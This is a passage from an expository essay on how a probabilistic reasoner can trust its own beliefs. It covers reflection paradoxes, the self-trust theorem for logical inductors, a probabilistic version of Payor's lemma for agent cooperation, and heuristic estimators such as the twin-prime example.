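P can also be certain of something false about itself. If L is equivalent to "P(L) < 1", the principle forces P(L) to be 1, so P is certain that the probability it assigns to L is slightly less than 1.

Finally, P can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the principle. If it did, and also assigned probability 1 to the statement that it obeys the laws of probability, it would have to assign probability 1 to the statement that P(L) is 1, and so to L being false. But the principle already gives L probability 1. As with PA, each instance of a kind of reflection holds for P, but P can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that they all hold.

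### Trusting one's own probabilities exactly

The engineer needed a high probability for x *given* that she believes x. Philosophers have proposed an exact version of this for rational belief:

P(φ | P(φ) = a) = a,

where the bar means "given that". The principle says that if you learn that your probability for φ is a, you should give φ the probability a. Bas van Fraassen took it to be uncontroversial, but Cieśliński and colleagues prove that it can't be added to their theory. Given that λ has probability 1, λ is false, since λ says that it doesn't. The principle demands that λ be certain in that case, so P must give the case probability 0. This makes λ certain, and necessitation then makes P certain that λ has probability 1.

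Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction from a much weaker principle, that one should give probability 0 to "A is true, and its rational probability is 0". Let L be equivalent to "the rational probability of L is 0". Then the conjunction "L, and the rational probability of L is 0" is equivalent to L, so the rational probability of L is 0. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L, and a proved sentence shouldn't have probability 0.

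Schechter observes that in simple diagrams of worlds this principle behaves like □(□A → A), which Demski calls trust. The argument doesn't use proof by contradiction or any rule for "if", so the usual ways of changing logic to avoid the liar paradox don't easily block it. Schechter thinks rejecting the principle may be the best response, though doing so comes close to giving up on principles of this type. The next approach instead avoids the paradox by letting the trust be approximate.

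### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that computes probabilities for mathematical sentences and revises them each day while a slower process publishes theorems. For example, on day n the process might publish every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 0.75. A *trader* is a program that places orders each day, and it is efficient if its running time on day n is polynomial in n. On each day, the trader's holdings have a possible value for every way of assigning true and false to sentences that fits the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if, over all days, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound.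 A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day. It risks only what it spends before the theorem is proved, and after that it gains 50 cents a day, so the market is not a logical inductor. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, it spends $5. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are together worth at least $10.

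Garrabrant and colleagues also prevent the liar paradox by requiring traders' orders to change continuously with prices. Suppose a share pays $1 if its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every price from 50 cents up, no price would balance their orders. Under the continuity requirement, a trader that switches from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither. A fixed-point theorem then shows that suitable prices exist, and the program can compute close enough approximations to them. For a sequence of sentences of the form "my price on day n is below 80 cents", the prices tend to 80 cents.

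The prices can become accurate long before the proofs are found. If a program can write out a sequence of theorems efficiently, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however long its proof is. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in PA. If PA is consistent, a logical inductor learns from experience not to expect the search to succeed within n steps, 2ⁿ steps, or any other computable number of steps, though it never becomes certain that the search will fail forever. It thus gains confidence in PA, even though PA can't prove its own consistency.

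### The self-trust theorem

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later probabilities. The exact statement concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which a program can write out efficiently. For each day n it uses:

- a later day f(n), which a program can work out by the time that day arrives;
- a threshold pₙ, which an efficient program can calculate from the prices so far, by a rule that responds continuously to them;
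- a positive margin δₙ, which an efficient program can also calculate;
- a weight wₙ, which is 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, is 1 if the price exceeds pₙ by at least δₙ, and rises steadily in between.

Let Eₙ be the average value expected on day n, and let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem states that

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · wₙ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(wₙ),

where ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short tends to zero as n grows.

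If the weight were 1 for "I will give φₙ more than pₙ" and 0 otherwise, one could divide both sides by its expected value. The theorem would then mean that, given that I will later consider φₙ more than pₙ likely, I already consider it at least pₙ likely. For instance, if the engineer gives a probability of 0.2 to being more than 95% confident in the bridge tomorrow, she must give at least 0.19 today to being that confident *and* right. She can therefore trust her future judgment without believing today that the bridge will hold, a combination that Löb's theorem rules out for a reflexive reasoner of type 4.

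Roughly, this holds because a trader would profit from any lasting distrust. It could buy the combination on the left cheaply today and sell pₙ units of the weight on the right. If the weight is above zero on day f(n), the price of φₙ that day is above pₙ, so what the trader bought is worth more than what it owes.

The theorem would be false if a sharp threshold replaced the gradual weight. Let φₙ be the sentence "my price for φₙ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If that price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so the agent shouldn't defer to its later self about φₙ. But the later price will be very close to 50 cents, where the gradual weight is almost zero, so the theorem requires almost nothing there.

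The theorem is much less useful to an agent that has to act on a particular day. The shortfall tends to zero, but Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how fast. One can replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, since no trader can make unlimited profits from finitely many days. The theorem is also about sequences, so it implies little about a single bridge unless the question about it belongs to a long series of similar ones.

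Dividing by the expected weight also needs care. If the agent thinks it less and less likely that it will become confident, both sides tend to zero, and the theorem permits distrust in exactly those rare cases. Those cases would matter most to an agent that relies on proofs to warn it of rare disasters.

A logical inductor doesn't choose actions, or even decide what to think about next. Getting from its beliefs to trust in later choices requires further assumptions, such as the faith in joint argmax used by Demski and colleagues. But the theorem shows that a computable reasoner can come to trust its future conclusions in general without already believing them.

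### Payor's lemma with probabilities

If Löb's theorem fails for p-belief, agents that reason with probabilities can't use it to cooperate as two FairBots do. They may still be able to use Payor's lemma, which says that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. Its six-line proof uses distribution only once, on the tautology x → (□x → x), and this step loses no certainty because the tautology is a theorem.

Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) therefore needs only two assumptions about P:

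- if ⊢ a, then ⊢ P(a) = 1;
- if ⊢ a → b, then ⊢ P(a) ≤ P(b).

By the second assumption, x can't be more probable than □x → x, so the theory proves □x → □(□x → x). The rest of the proof is unchanged. The opening counterexample doesn't conflict with the lemma, because that agent trusted itself about x even though x was false, and the lemma requires a proof that such trust implies x.

Demski wasn't sure that these assumptions are consistent with the other laws of probability. Giving every sentence probability 1 trivially satisfies the two assumptions alone. The problem is that a theory that can state the rules its own probabilities follow can also form liar sentences about them. Cieśliński and colleagues answer the question with a theory that they prove consistent. It includes the ordinary laws for "not" and "or", and has Demski's first assumption as a rule. It also proves that if φ → ψ has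 probability 1, then ψ is at least as probable as φ, which together with the rule gives the second assumption.

Their consistency proof uses an interpretation in which every probability is 0 or 1, so it doesn't describe an agent with realistic degrees of belief. They also show that adding a natural probability law for infinitely many alternatives leaves the theory consistent, but the theory then proves that some number has a certain property while also proving, for each particular number, that the number lacks it.

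Yudhister Kumar's *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* argues that the lemma holds in the logic of Christiano and his co-authors. The argument assumes that having probability 1 corresponds to being provable. A commenter points out that this is false in that logic, where the sentence L equivalent to "P(L) < 1" has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. In October 2024 Kumar added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused", while standing by some of its core intuitions.

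Something close to Kumar's conclusion does hold if ⊢ means "P is certain that". Suppose P is certain that □(□x → x) implies x.

- If P(x) were below 0.9, P would be certain that □x is false, and so certain of □x → x. By reflection it would be certain of □(□x → x), and hence of x, which is a contradiction.
- If P(x) is above 0.9, then so is the probability of □x → x, since that follows from x. P is again certain of □(□x → x), and so of x.

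The only exception is a probability of exactly 0.9, where reflection doesn't determine which side of the threshold P places it on. Demski's second assumption removes this exception. If P assigns probability 1 to the claim that □x → x is at least as probable as x, it assigns probability 0 to x reaching the threshold when □x → x doesn't.

Kumar applies the lemma to a group in which each agent has its own threshold for cooperating. Everyone cooperates if the evidence that the group will cooperate meets the highest threshold. This still assumes that an agent whose test succeeds is sure to cooperate. A commenter considers three agents that each cooperate with a probability of 0.9 when their tests succeed, so all three cooperate with a probability of at least 0.7. The lemma then proves only that the agents assign that probability to their joint cooperation. Whether they do cooperate depends on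 how accurate their probabilities are.

### Estimates that later arguments can overturn

A logical inductor learns which patterns tend to hold. Mathematicians also make estimates from arguments that fall short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and returns its best guess.

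The main example is pairs of primes that differ by two. A number chosen at random up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If nothing is known to connect the primality of x with that of x + 2, one can treat them as independent and expect about N/(ln N)² pairs. Further arguments raise this estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning predicts as many pairs that differ by one, but one number in each such pair is even, and the estimator should abandon its first guess when given this fact.

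An estimator that revises its probabilities when it hears new arguments might be able to trust itself more freely than a proof system can, because its belief that its estimates are good would itself be an estimate, which a later argument could overturn. But it could give a claim probability 1 and later withdraw it, as it would with the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by one. Trusting its estimates would therefore have to mean not expecting them to err in a particular direction, rather than expecting them to be right. Christiano and colleagues also expect that even a good estimator will sometimes give a worse estimate after hearing a valid argument, so it couldn't assume that each estimate improves on the last.

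Six properties have been proposed for a reasonable estimator, including that it respects proofs and ignores irrelevant arguments, but no estimator with all six was known when they were proposed. Such an estimator would have to respect proofs, so the diagonal lemma would supply it with liar sentences about its own estimates. Whether it could trust itself safely would depend on how it handled those sentences, which the six properties don't determine.
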